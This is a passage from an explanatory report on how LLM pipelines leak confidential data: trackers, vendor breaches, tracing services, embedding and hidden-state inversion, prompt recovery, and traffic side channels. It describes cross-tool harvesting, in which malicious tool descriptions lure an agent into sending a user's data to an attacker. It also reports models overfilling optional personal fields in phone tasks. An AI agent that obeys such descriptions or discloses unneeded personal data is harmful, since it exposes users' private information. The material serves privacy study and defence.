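Critics have disputed how much this matters. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, an announcement of early findings about four services, warned that "in some cases" a link was enough to read a conversation. ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, replied that those cases were limited to Grok and some Perplexity settings, and that the researchers had no evidence of any tracker reading a conversation. Both points seem right. For ChatGPT and Claude, the link identified a conversation but was not enough to open it.

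A test in the later manuscript comes closer to showing that someone reads the conversations. The researchers planted their own links in Grok chats, and over the following hours and days those links received 70 visits from 70 network addresses in 14 countries. Somebody or some program had evidently extracted the links, but the visits don't show that a tracker did it. A public page is open to search engines and other automated visitors, and Grok's own systems may have followed some of the links.

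Refusing cookies gives only partial protection. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after the researchers rejected non-essential cookies. An active service isn't necessarily collecting conversation data, but Cornelißen counted four of the nine chat services where trackers kept gathering data after a refusal. Paying for an account made no clear difference. Private chat modes did much better in another test. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbots. Seven of these had a private mode, and the researchers found that no outside company received conversation or identity data from a private chat.

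All three studies could miss data that leaves indirectly. Cornelißen reports that when a user accepted all cookies, Claude's website sent events to Anthropic's own domain, and Anthropic's servers forwarded them to eleven advertising platforms. Refusing cookies prevented this forwarding. An ad blocker doesn't block the events sent to Anthropic's domain, because it doesn't identify them as tracking, and it can't detect the forwarding between servers. An operator that wants to know what data its website shares has to check its server settings as well as browser traffic.

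### The Mixpanel breach and the value of account data

An analytics vendor that never receives a prompt can still leak useful information. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel on the website where developers manage their access to its models. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that attackers used a phishing text message to get into Mixpanel's systems in November 2025 and exported customer data.

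According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and organisation or user identifiers. The attackers got no chats, prompts, passwords, account keys or payment details. OpenAI first described the affected people as users of its developer service, then in December added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had filed help tickets or logged in to the developer website.

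Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 8 or 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. Until then, OpenAI probably couldn't tell exactly whom to warn. OpenAI announced the breach on 26 November and stopped using Mixpanel.

The stolen list is mainly useful for choosing and deceiving targets. Many of the people on it presumably control the keys to their employer's OpenAI account, and a fake security notice looks more convincing if it includes the correct organisation identifier. OpenAI warned its customers to expect such messages.

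Zero data retention would not have helped these customers, because it covers prompts and responses, and Mixpanel had neither. Conversations were not exposed because of where OpenAI had put Mixpanel's script. When Bekos and colleagues tested Writesonic, a writing assistant, Mixpanel was one of six companies that received both email addresses and conversation data from it. A similar break-in could have exposed what Writesonic's users were asking about as well as who they were.

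### What a tracing service receives

Operators send conversation data to tracing services on purpose, whereas browser scripts usually pick it up by accident. When the assistant gives a wrong answer, an engineer can't tell from the answer alone whether the search returned the wrong clause, the model misread the right one, or the calendar service returned nothing, so the application records each step.

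To set this up, a developer adds the tracing vendor's library to the application. The library records each step's start time, end time, input and output, and gives all the steps of one request a shared identifier. It sends these records to the vendor in the background. A full trace of the Northgate question might contain the following.

| Step | Text in the trace |
|---|---|
| Safety check | The question and the verdict |
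| Embedding | The question |
| Document search | Every passage that the search returned, with a score |
| First model call | The whole prompt and the tool call |
| Calendar search | "Halden", the date range, the matching entries |
| Second model call | The whole prompt again, the calendar entries, the answer |
| Final safety check | The answer and the verdict |

The question appears in four of these records and clause 14 in three. An engineer who masks the prompts but forgets to mask the document search would leave the clause in the trace, so settings that keep content out of traces have to cover every step that carries it.

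A tracing vendor can receive more data than the router. If a search returns ten passages and the application uses the best three, the router receives only those three, but the trace may contain all ten. The vendor may also receive traces of requests that failed before reaching the router.

The tracing vendor also has to store the traces it receives, because engineers read them after something has gone wrong. A firm might have a zero data retention agreement with its model host while its tracing vendor keeps the same prompts for a month, which would make the tracing vendor the better target for an intruder.

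Tracing data usually travels from server to server, where outsiders can't observe it, so the closest evidence concerns monitoring tools that run in the browser. Jazlan and colleagues found that Character.AI had configured Sentry, an error-monitoring service, to receive each user's email address and network address. They consider neither necessary for typical error monitoring. Claude sent cookies identifying the user and the user's organisation to Datadog, another monitoring service. On Claude and Mistral, Intercom's support widget received the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the widget.

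Three other chatbots sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay tool. Their privacy policies named several vendors but not Clarity. Microsoft's Copilot also used Clarity, but the data that Jazlan and colleagues captured there contained message identifiers and the order of the messages, with no readable text. Developers can evidently run such a tool without giving it the conversation, and the same is probably true of a tracing library. If nobody decides what to exclude, the application may send everything.

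### What a calendar search gives away

*Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues, describes a tool as having four parts: a name, a description of when to use it, a list of the arguments it accepts, and the code that runs when it is called. The model sees the name, the description and the argument list. If it calls the tool, it fills in the arguments from whatever is in the prompt. The tool's developer therefore chooses what data to request, while the model selects what to send. The operator has no influence on either unless it reviews the argument list or checks the calls.

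For the Northgate question, the calendar service needs the word "Halden" and an end date of 30 June. Suppose the search finds one entry, on 24 June, with the title "Halden: exit options, Northgate". The lawyers typed that entry into the calendar weeks ago, so the calendar company already had the text. From the search, the company learns that somebody at the firm needed this entry today, out of the thousands it stores, and that 30 June matters, a date the calendar may not mention anywhere.

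A reader can infer more from the fragments together than from each one separately. "Halden" alone could be the Norwegian town. Next to "Northgate" it looks like a deal between two companies, and the account name shows that a law firm is involved. "Exit options" suggests that one side wants to leave, and the end date suggests a deadline. An employee of the calendar company who has never seen the contract could guess that Northgate may withdraw from something involving Halden by the end of June, which is very close to the question the lawyer typed. If either company is publicly traded, that guess could be worth money.

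A model can disclose information that a tool's provider would otherwise have to guess. If the calendar tool has an optional field for the purpose of a search, a model trying to be helpful might write "check whether Northgate can withdraw under clause 14". *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) reports a test of five leading models on 300 tasks in ten phone apps. The most persistent failure across the models was filling in optional personal fields that the task did not require. A form in a phone app differs from a tool's argument list, but in both the model must decide whether to fill in an optional field.

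Developers also make this mistake. Jazlan and colleagues found that, to display a map, the chatbot Genspark sent Google Maps the user's entire prompt, "pregnancy test near me". The map needed only a location or a cleaned-up search for a place.

Some tools also request more data than they need. Jazlan and colleagues cite two audits of Actions, which connect custom versions of ChatGPT to outside services. The audits found that some Actions collected data prohibited by OpenAI's rules, and that only 5.8% disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies. An operator can trim the arguments before the application sends them, but must first work out which ones the tool uses, and a developer who wants the extra data has no reason to help.

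### Tools that collect data meant for other tools

A malicious tool can also influence what the model sends it. Models choose tools largely by their descriptions, so a dishonest developer can describe a tool as a useful companion to a popular one, for example by saying it prepares the popular tool's input. The model then calls the malicious tool just before the popular one and sends it the same data. Li and colleagues call this cross-tool harvesting. In the Northgate pipeline, a supposed date-formatting tool could receive the Halden search before the calendar service does. A tool that runs after the calendar search could also request the results.

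Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to measure how often this works, and presented their work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Chord takes a real tool, generates a malicious companion for it, and gives a test agent a task that would normally use the real tool. The researchers ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building LLM applications. The agent called the malicious companion for at least 75% of the tools. For 72% of those, the companion also harvested data, or roughly 54% of all the tools tested. The data that malicious tools could take in the experiments included names, physical addresses and records of medical searches. Several existing defences failed to prevent the attacks.

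These percentages apply once a malicious tool is already among the tools the model can choose from. They don't measure how many such tools exist or how often operators install them, so they don't show that half of all LLM applications leak data this way. An operator could plausibly install a malicious tool by mistake, though. LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools, and a developer who imports a set may not read every description in it. A tool can also fetch its description from its developer's server at runtime, so the wording may change after a review.

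There are too many tools for anyone to check by hand. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace reached more than 20,000 tools in about a year and that another listed over 934,000 within months of its launch. In the paper's tests on thousands of tools, automated scanners missed malicious tools and flagged harmless ones.

How much data a malicious tool can take depends largely on where its code runs. A tool on another company's server receives the arguments and has access to whatever it returns. A tool installed on the operator's own machine doesn't automatically receive the prompt either, but Hu and colleagues point out that it inherits the agent's access to files, which may include the agent's stored memories, document collection and passwords. A date converter installed on the law firm's server might therefore be able to open the contract, while whoever runs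 the calendar service would have to infer the Halden deal from a few words and a date.

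## Recovering text from embeddings and model outputs

The vector database in the Northgate pipeline can receive even less text than the calendar service. If the law firm keeps its contracts on its own server and sends out only their embeddings, the database company stores rows of numbers and receives one more row with each search. Whether the company can learn confidential text from these rows depends on how hard it is to turn the numbers back into words, a process called inversion.

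An operator should first check that the text stays on its own server, since a vendor that also stores the passages can read them without inverting the embeddings.

### Encoding without a key

Encryption uses a secret key to turn text into ciphertext. Without the key, someone with the ciphertext learns almost nothing except roughly how long the text is. An embedding model, or encoder, has no key, so anyone who can download it or buy access to it can compute the same embedding from the same text. A good cipher also makes the ciphertexts of similar sentences look unrelated, whereas an encoder has to give similar sentences similar numbers for search to work.

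An observer can use this without inverting any embeddings. Suppose an employee of the database company hears a rumour about Northgate. The employee can embed the sentence "Northgate wants to withdraw from a purchase" and check whether any of the law firm's rows are close to it. This is an ordinary search that the employee shouldn't be running. The employee has to guess the subject, but testing a guess takes little effort.

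### How much text fits in a vector

A typical embedding is large enough to contain a short text in full. Take a text of 32 tokens, or about 24 English words, from a vocabulary of 32,000. Specifying each token takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so the text needs about 480 bits. A typical embedding has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits, about 51 times as many. If it had fewer than 480 bits, some texts would have to share an embedding, and nobody could tell from the embedding alone which of them was the original. With 24,576 bits, there is room for every such text to have a different embedding.

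This answers the objection about size, but it doesn't prove that inversion works. An encoder that returned the same 768 numbers for every text would produce output of the same size and reveal nothing. Even if every text had its own embedding, recovering the text from it might be impractical. A cryptographic hash function could produce 24,576 bits and give practically every text a different value, but an attacker would still have to guess the whole text correctly.

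Embeddings are easier to invert than hashes because a partly correct guess helps the attacker. The embedding of a half-right sentence is usually closer to the target than that of an unrelated sentence, so the attacker can tell which guesses are improving. The attacker can't do this with hashes, because the hash of a half-right sentence looks as random as any other.

### Guess, re-embed, correct

Let *E*(*x*) be the embedding of a text *x*, and let *v* be the vector that the attacker has obtained. Inversion is then a search for the text

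*x̂* = arg maxₓ cos(*E*(*x*), *v*),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. There are 32,000³², or about 10¹⁴⁴, possible texts of 32 tokens. The attacker can't try them all and needs a way to make good guesses.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built vec2text, a program that recovers text from its embedding. They embedded five million Wikipedia passages with GTR-base, an open encoder, and trained a language model to predict a passage from its embedding. The first prediction typically had many of the right words but was almost never exactly right. A second model then took the prediction, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and wrote a better version. The program embedded the new version and repeated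 the correction up to 50 times.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* includes an example of recovering a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. After one correction, the recovered sentence had his name but the wrong birth date and the wrong town. The second correction fixed the year, the third fixed the day and the town, and the fourth added a missing comma, making the sentence identical to the original.

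With one candidate per round, vec2text recovered 41% of 32-token passages exactly. When it followed several candidates at once and kept those closest to *v*, it recovered 92%. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the test with the published models and got 94%. Morris and colleagues also tried vec2text on short extracts from clinical notes that contained invented patient names. It recovered 26% of the extracts exactly, but 89% of the full names. Some of its mistakes were small, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

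The training data is fairly easy to collect if the encoder is public. Morris and colleagues calculate that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each through OpenAI would have cost $35 in 2023. Their slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) reports results for newer commercial encoders on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a typed question. Ignoring capitalization, vec2text exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets from embeddings made with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It recovered less from Mistral's encoder in every category. Vec2text made at most five rounds of corrections and followed one candidate, so an attacker who used more rounds or candidates might recover more.

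Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may partly explain the health result. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how well the attack would do without a real embedding, or how often it recovered names. The lawyer's question has 78 characters, so judging by the figure for general instructions, the chance of recovering it exactly is roughly one in four. The true chance is probably lower, since "Northgate" and "Halden" are unusual words. But an attacker who recovered everything except "Halden" would still learn a lot.

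### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for each encoder. Later attacks reduce this work in different ways, usually at some cost in accuracy.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, train a text generator once, on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder. To use it on someone else's embeddings, the attacker needs a few leaked pairs, meaning stored vectors whose text the attacker already knows. A law firm might create such pairs by indexing its published articles under recognisable file names. The attacker then computes the matrix *W* that minimises

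Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ*W*‖²,

where *v*ᵢ is a leaked vector and *a*ᵢ is the attacker's own embedding of the same text. Multiplying any other stolen vector by *W* translates it into numbers the generator can read. With one leaked pair, ALGEN scored about 10 on ROUGE-L, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Random vectors scored 7, so a single pair isn't worth much. The score passed 20 with 30 pairs and reached about 40 with 1,000.

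An attacker who can query the encoder doesn't need leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method in which an ordinary language model proposes the next word of a sentence. A program embeds each partial sentence, keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding *v*, and continues from there. It then searches again for sentences similar to the best result, and a correction model combines the attempts. The researchers trained the correction model on one encoder's output, and it also worked on three others. The process takes about 90 seconds per text on one graphics processor.

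They also tested an earlier stage of the program on the opening words of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions, depending on the encoder, leaked some information about the original. That is a low bar, because a correct topic counts, but the reconstructions often contained more. One garbled result mentioned St Lucie, printing and a picture making money, which was most of what the email said.

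*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries by scoring most candidates with the attacker's own encoder, using a matrix like ALGEN's to translate between that encoder and the target encoder. It sends only promising candidates to the target encoder and recalculates the matrix as the results arrive. Each text takes about 2,180 queries, totaling 13,880 tokens. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues used, inverting 10,000 texts would cost about $14.

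The attack in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) runs without querying the encoder. It starts with 32 blank positions and fills them in over eight passes, each guided by the embedding *v*. The attacker needs the encoder beforehand to prepare two million training texts. After that, monitoring the embedding service for suspicious queries would not detect the attack.

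| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the stolen vector | What it recovers from short texts |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text, Morris and colleagues | Millions of embedded texts for training; encoder queries during the attack | 92% of 32-token passages exactly |
| ALGEN, Chen and colleagues | Up to 1,000 leaked pairs; 150,000 public texts | ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 with 1,000 pairs |
| Zero-shot inversion, Zhang and colleagues | Encoder queries; one reusable correction model | Word overlap (F1) of 50 to 60 out of 100 |
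| Zero2Text, Kim and colleagues | About 2,180 encoder queries per text | ROUGE-L of 17 to 26 |
| Masked diffusion, Xiao | Two million embedded texts for training | 75% to 81% of tokens |

The attacks were tested on different texts and encoders, so the table does not rank them. The measures also differ in strictness. The program that recovered 81% of tokens got about six of every 32 wrong, so it could score high on that measure and still rarely recover a whole passage exactly.

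### Long passages, unfamiliar subjects and unknown encoders

Exact recovery gets much harder as texts get longer. Against an older OpenAI encoder, vec2text recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those of about 81. Seputis and Langerak found that vec2text works best on texts of the length it was trained on, and their scores on several sets of longer texts were well below the original ones. The gist of longer texts seems easier to recover than the exact wording. In the zero-shot attack, word overlap stayed near 50 for texts from 16 to 128 tokens.

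None of these experiments went beyond 128 tokens, and document search systems often store passages of several hundred, so an attacker would probably not recover all of clause 14 word for word. Short texts, including titles, chat messages and users' questions, are more exposed. Users' searches may therefore reveal more to the database company than the stored contracts do.

Some attacks also do worse on unfamiliar subjects. When Kim and colleagues gave ALGEN 1,000 pairs from a general web collection and tested it on other texts, it scored a ROUGE-L of about 15 against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, compared with 41 in the original study. *Zero2Text* scored about 25 on both web passages and medical abstracts. Vec2text scored about 9 on the web passages, but the researchers gave it 1,000 training pairs instead of millions, which makes the comparison rather unfair.

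Even text that makes no sense can be recovered from its embedding. Seputis and Langerak embedded passwords from a 2015 leak with the older OpenAI encoder, and vec2text recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The version of vec2text for GTR-base recovered none. Neither version was trained on passwords, so an attacker who trained one on them would presumably recover more.

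*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping the choice of encoder secret offers limited protection. Its program, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into those of a known one. It needs a large collection of vectors from each encoder, but the two collections can come from entirely different texts. The translated vectors must look like real output of the known encoder, translating a vector there and back must return the original, and vectors that were close together must stay close.

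On questions and answers similar to its training data, vec2vec usually matched a translated vector to the right text among 8,192 candidates. Patient records were harder to match: the right record came first every time between two closely related encoders, but only 1% of the time between GTR-base and an encoder called E5. In most experiments, the researchers trained vec2vec on a million vectors from each encoder, and a small firm's database might not contain that many. Keeping the encoder secret therefore helps most when the collection is small and specialised and the encoder differs a lot from the public ones.

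### What each defence costs in search quality

Researchers usually measure search quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the results. For recovered text, the table gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on runs of words that match the original, and a simpler word-overlap score from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Effect on search quality | Effect on recovery | Basis |
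|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise of strength 0.01 | About 2% lower | BLEU falls by 87% | Test by Morris and colleagues |
| The same noise, if the attacker removes some of it first | The same | BLEU is 22% to 28% lower than without noise | Test by Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* |
| Rounding each number to 8 bits | nDCG at most 0.005 lower | BLEU falls from 36–63 to 16–27 | Test by Seputis and Langerak |
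| Embedding invented questions instead of documents | nDCG from 0.075 lower to 0.038 higher | Average word overlap falls from 0.91 to 0.27 | Test by Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* |
| Secret scaling | None | None | Normalising the vectors undoes it |
| Secret rotation | None | Depends on what the attacker has | Arithmetic |
| Encrypted vectors | No figure from these studies | The vendor cannot read the vectors | Design of the encryption |
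| Encoder and index in-house | None, if the encoder stays the same | The vendor has no vectors | Design of the pipeline |

The operator adds noise by changing each number in an embedding by a small random amount, and a strength of 0.01 means that these changes have a standard deviation of 0.01. For a 768-number embedding with a vector length of 1, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. If the embeddings of the attacker's own guesses also come back with noise, the two errors combine to about 0.39. Vec2text's corrector relies on the difference between the guess and target embeddings, so it ends up trying to correct differences caused by the noise.

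Wang and colleagues added a program that estimates and removes some of the noise before the embeddings reach the corrector. They trained it with a statistical method that needs only noisy embeddings and the strength of the noise. An attacker can estimate that strength by embedding the same text about ten times. A program trained for a strength of 0.01 still worked fairly well when the true value was between 0.005 and 0.018, so a defender would gain little by varying the noise within that range. On longer news texts, however, recovery was poor with or without noise.

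Adding noise of 0.01 to the embeddings had almost no effect on Zhang and colleagues' attack. Noise of 0.1 roughly halved the overlap between the recovered and original text, but it also made the embeddings useless for search. Kim and colleagues tested noise with a formal privacy guarantee. At the strongest setting, *Zero2Text*'s ROUGE-L fell from about 26 to 14, but they report no search quality for that setting.

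If noise added to the embeddings is small enough for search to keep working, the database employee can still use searches to learn about the stored text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* notes that a low recovery score doesn't rule out coarser inferences, such as a patient's area of treatment.

In the table, recovery falls sharply when each number in a vector is rounded to 8 bits, even though the remaining 6,144 bits per vector are far more than the 480 that a short text needs. This is probably because Seputis and Langerak used attack models trained on unrounded numbers. Rounding involves no secret, so an attacker could round the training data in the same way. Until someone tests that, operators should round vectors to save storage and not count on any privacy gain.

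Instead of storing embeddings of a document, Feng and colleagues store embeddings of questions that the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and the operator embeds ten of them and keeps a private list of which question belongs to which document. An attacker who inverts one vector gets a question. When the attacker knew the method and combined several vectors, the average overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The tests used documents cut to 32 tokens.

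This hides a document's wording better than its subject. Together, the invented questions contained 48% to 80% of a document's tokens, depending on the collection. For the partner's memo, a language model might well invent the question "Can Northgate withdraw from the Halden purchase?"

One defence is to apply a secret transformation to the embeddings, which is meant to serve as the key they otherwise lack. Multiplying every vector by a secret number gives no protection, because the attacker can rescale each vector to length 1. Rotating every vector by a secret matrix *Q* is better, because an attacker who has only the public encoder can no longer compare guesses with the stored vectors. Exact search still returns the same results, since a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. But ALGEN's matrix *W* can absorb a rotation, so an attacker with enough leaked pairs would do as well as before.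 Chen and colleagues tested several defences, including noise and a linear transformation designed for watermarking, and found none effective. Without leaked pairs, the attacker would face a problem similar to the one vec2vec addresses, in which the encoder is unknown.

Ordinary encryption protects vectors but destroys the similarities that search depends on. Many vendors encrypt the disks that store vectors and decrypt the data to search it. That helps if someone steals a disk, but the vendor can still read the vectors. More elaborate schemes can compute similarities on encrypted vectors or, like *Spruce*, split each lookup between two servers. Their main drawback is extra computation and network traffic, though approximations that speed them up can also make results worse. The server may still learn which entries a search accesses.

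Keeping the encoder and the index in-house removes the database company and the embedding service from the pipeline. Search quality stays the same if the firm already uses an open encoder, but it may fall if the firm has to give up a better commercial one. A million embeddings of 768 numbers take about 3 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. For a collection of that size, running the index locally is probably simpler than any other defence, although the selected passages still go to the model host.

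### Hidden states from a model split between two machines

An operator could try to hide prompts from the model host by running part of the model itself. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that the next layer uses. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes split inference, in which the client runs the first layers and sends the hidden states, but not the text, to a server that runs the rest.

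An embedding is one list of numbers for a whole passage, whereas split inference sends the third party a list for each token. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits per token, although 15 would be enough to identify the token.

In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, which also helps the attacker. Somebody who has the client's layers can in principle test each of the 32,000 possible first tokens, keep the one whose state matches, and move on to the second. For 32 tokens, this takes about a million trials, instead of the 10¹⁴⁴ needed to test every possible sequence. The host usually has those layers because it supplied the model.

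Other observers may have hidden states but no access to the client's layers. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) considers an outside auditor who receives the states for analysis. The auditor can collect texts similar to the client's, obtain the hidden states for those texts, and train a model to translate states into text as if they were a foreign language. The study found that its attacks also worked on states from deep in the model.

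This finding conflicts with the idea that each further layer hides more of the input. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which recovery was much less successful at deeper layers. Both findings can be true, since a weak attack may fail to extract information that a better one can. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work showing that different inputs produce different hidden states, so the input is recoverable in principle.

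*Inverting the Hidden* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs images as well as text from split models that take both. It separates the image's hidden states from the text's, reconstructs each input, and adjusts the reconstructions until their hidden states match the intercepted ones, much as vec2text does with embeddings.

Defences for hidden states are similar to those for embeddings. Clients can add noise to the states or remove parts of the network that carry private detail, but either can make the model's answers worse. Some designs run the sensitive steps in protected hardware instead. Without any of these defences, an operator should treat hidden states as a copy of the prompt.

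### Inferring the prompt from responses and probabilities

Some observers see a model's output but not its prompt. A safety filter might check only answers, and a cautious operator might log answers and discard prompts. A person can often guess the question from the answer, and researchers have built programs that reconstruct the prompt.

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers two attackers. The first controls the last of several machines that run a model in sequence, and tries to recover a user's prompt from a single output. The second uses a web service and tries to recover its hidden system prompt by asking many questions and comparing the answers, which all depend on that prompt. Both attackers can also run the underlying model themselves, which is realistic when the service uses an open model.

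Token probabilities reveal more than the output text. Before each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then usually picks one of the likelier ones. Suppose the answer to the lawyer begins "Northgate may terminate". The probabilities might show that "withdraw" was almost as likely as "terminate", which suggests that "withdraw" was in the question. Some model hosts return a few of the highest probabilities on request, which developers use to estimate the model's confidence.

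*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) recovers hidden prompts by combining a model's probabilities from several consecutive tokens. The method recovered the exact text of 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods did, and in one test the rate rose from 17% to 60%. Probabilities from a few tokens revealed much of a prompt, but words such as "afraid" appeared only after several more. Prompts were harder to recover from chat models than from base models, which have had no training in conversation, because base models tend to repeat the prompt word for word.

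These methods can produce a plausible but wrong prompt. Skapars and colleagues instead search for an input that makes the model produce the observed output scores, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Their program recovered natural texts of up to 17 tokens and never returned a wrong one. The program requires full access to the model, and they tested it on models of up to three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They don't consider any earlier method reliable when the attacker has only the output text or the scores.

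The Northgate prompt contains several contract passages and a memo, so these methods seem unlikely to recover it exactly from the answer. A short system prompt is a more realistic target, since any user can collect as many answers as the service allows. Operators should keep passwords and client names out of the system prompt, and should request and record probabilities only if the application uses them.

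## What sizes, timings and token counts reveal

A network carrier sees the size and timing of a request's encrypted packets, but not the request's text or embedding. A billing service may receive only a token count and a price. Both hold metadata, which is data about a request other than its content, such as its size, time, token count, model and account.

Metadata can reveal content when only a few messages are possible. Suppose the law firm's application asks a model whether a clause permits withdrawal and tells it to reply only "yes" or "no". The encrypted "yes" is one byte longer than the encrypted "no", so anyone who measures the packet can tell which answer was sent. The billing service would learn nothing, because each answer probably counts as one token.

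*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) cites research in which the number of output tokens revealed the language a model was translating into, or the category it had chosen for a text. Input token counts can reveal just as much. If the firm's assistant pasted the whole of a 41,386-token contract into every prompt about it, each request would have slightly more input tokens than that, and a week of billing records would show which lawyers were working on the deal. An operator can reduce this risk by rounding the counts it stores.

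### How streaming exposes a sequence of sizes

A streaming server wraps each token, or each small group of tokens, in a short message with some fixed fields, and TLS encrypts the message. Modern TLS ciphers can encrypt text of any length without rounding it up, so

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant. Encryption doesn't hide the length unless the application adds padding first. An answer of 300 tokens can therefore give the carrier 300 sizes and 299 gaps. The question usually travels in one piece, so the carrier gets only its total size.

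*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an observer can work out token lengths from packet sizes. Each packet from DeepSeek's chatbot contained 102 bytes of fixed data, so a 109-byte packet held a seven-character token. DeepSeek's service for developers put several tokens in one packet, with about 264 fixed bytes per token. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens totalling 12 characters (804 = 3 × 264 + 12). The gaps between packets show which tokens the model produced together and where it paused.

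Several kinds of company have some of this data. One is a content delivery network, which carries web traffic through servers near the user. If it relays connections without decrypting them, it sees what the carrier sees. If it decrypts them, it can also read the text. Even when a router runs in isolated hardware, sizes and timings are visible from outside.

| Observer | Packet sizes and gaps | Token counts | Other data |
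|---|---|---|---|
| Network carrier, or a delivery network that only relays | Yes | Estimates from the sizes | Addresses, usually the server's name |
| Billing service | No | Exact totals for each request | Account, model, price |
| Monitoring service, with text switched off | Usually just the wait for the first token and the total time | Exact totals for each step | Tool names, errors, user identifiers |
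| Another customer of the same model host | Only for its own requests | Only for its own requests | How quickly the host answers its guesses |

### Whisper Leak and the money-laundering question

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether the sequence of sizes and gaps reveals the subject of a conversation. Their target topic was the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, including "Is it a no-no to launder money?", and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. Random extra spaces in the prompts kept caching from distorting the timings.

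The researchers recorded the sizes of the encrypted records in every streamed answer and the time between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes, the timings or both. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of training to test whether the classifiers could recognise unfamiliar wordings.

Recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. The study's main score, AUPRC, summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would have scored about 50%. The best classifier reached at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models. Sizes generally revealed more than gaps. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the score was 98.6% using sizes alone and 76.7% using gaps alone.

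The test data contained almost as many target conversations as unrelated ones, but target conversations are much rarer in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one about money laundering. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | AUPRC | Precision at 10% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
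| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 mini | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For seventeen models, the projected precision was 100% at 10% recall. If that held in practice, a carrier could flag one in ten people who asked about money laundering without flagging anyone else.

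### What 100% precision would take

Suppose 10 million conversations on other subjects pass through a carrier, along with 1,000 about money laundering. A classifier with 10% recall finds 100 of the 1,000. For half of its alerts to be correct, it can raise only 100 false alarms in 10 million conversations, which is a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. With a rate of one in 1,000, which would be fine for many purposes, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, and only 1% of its alerts would be correct. In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *N* the number of unrelated conversations per target,

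precision = *r* / (*r* + *N* × *f*).

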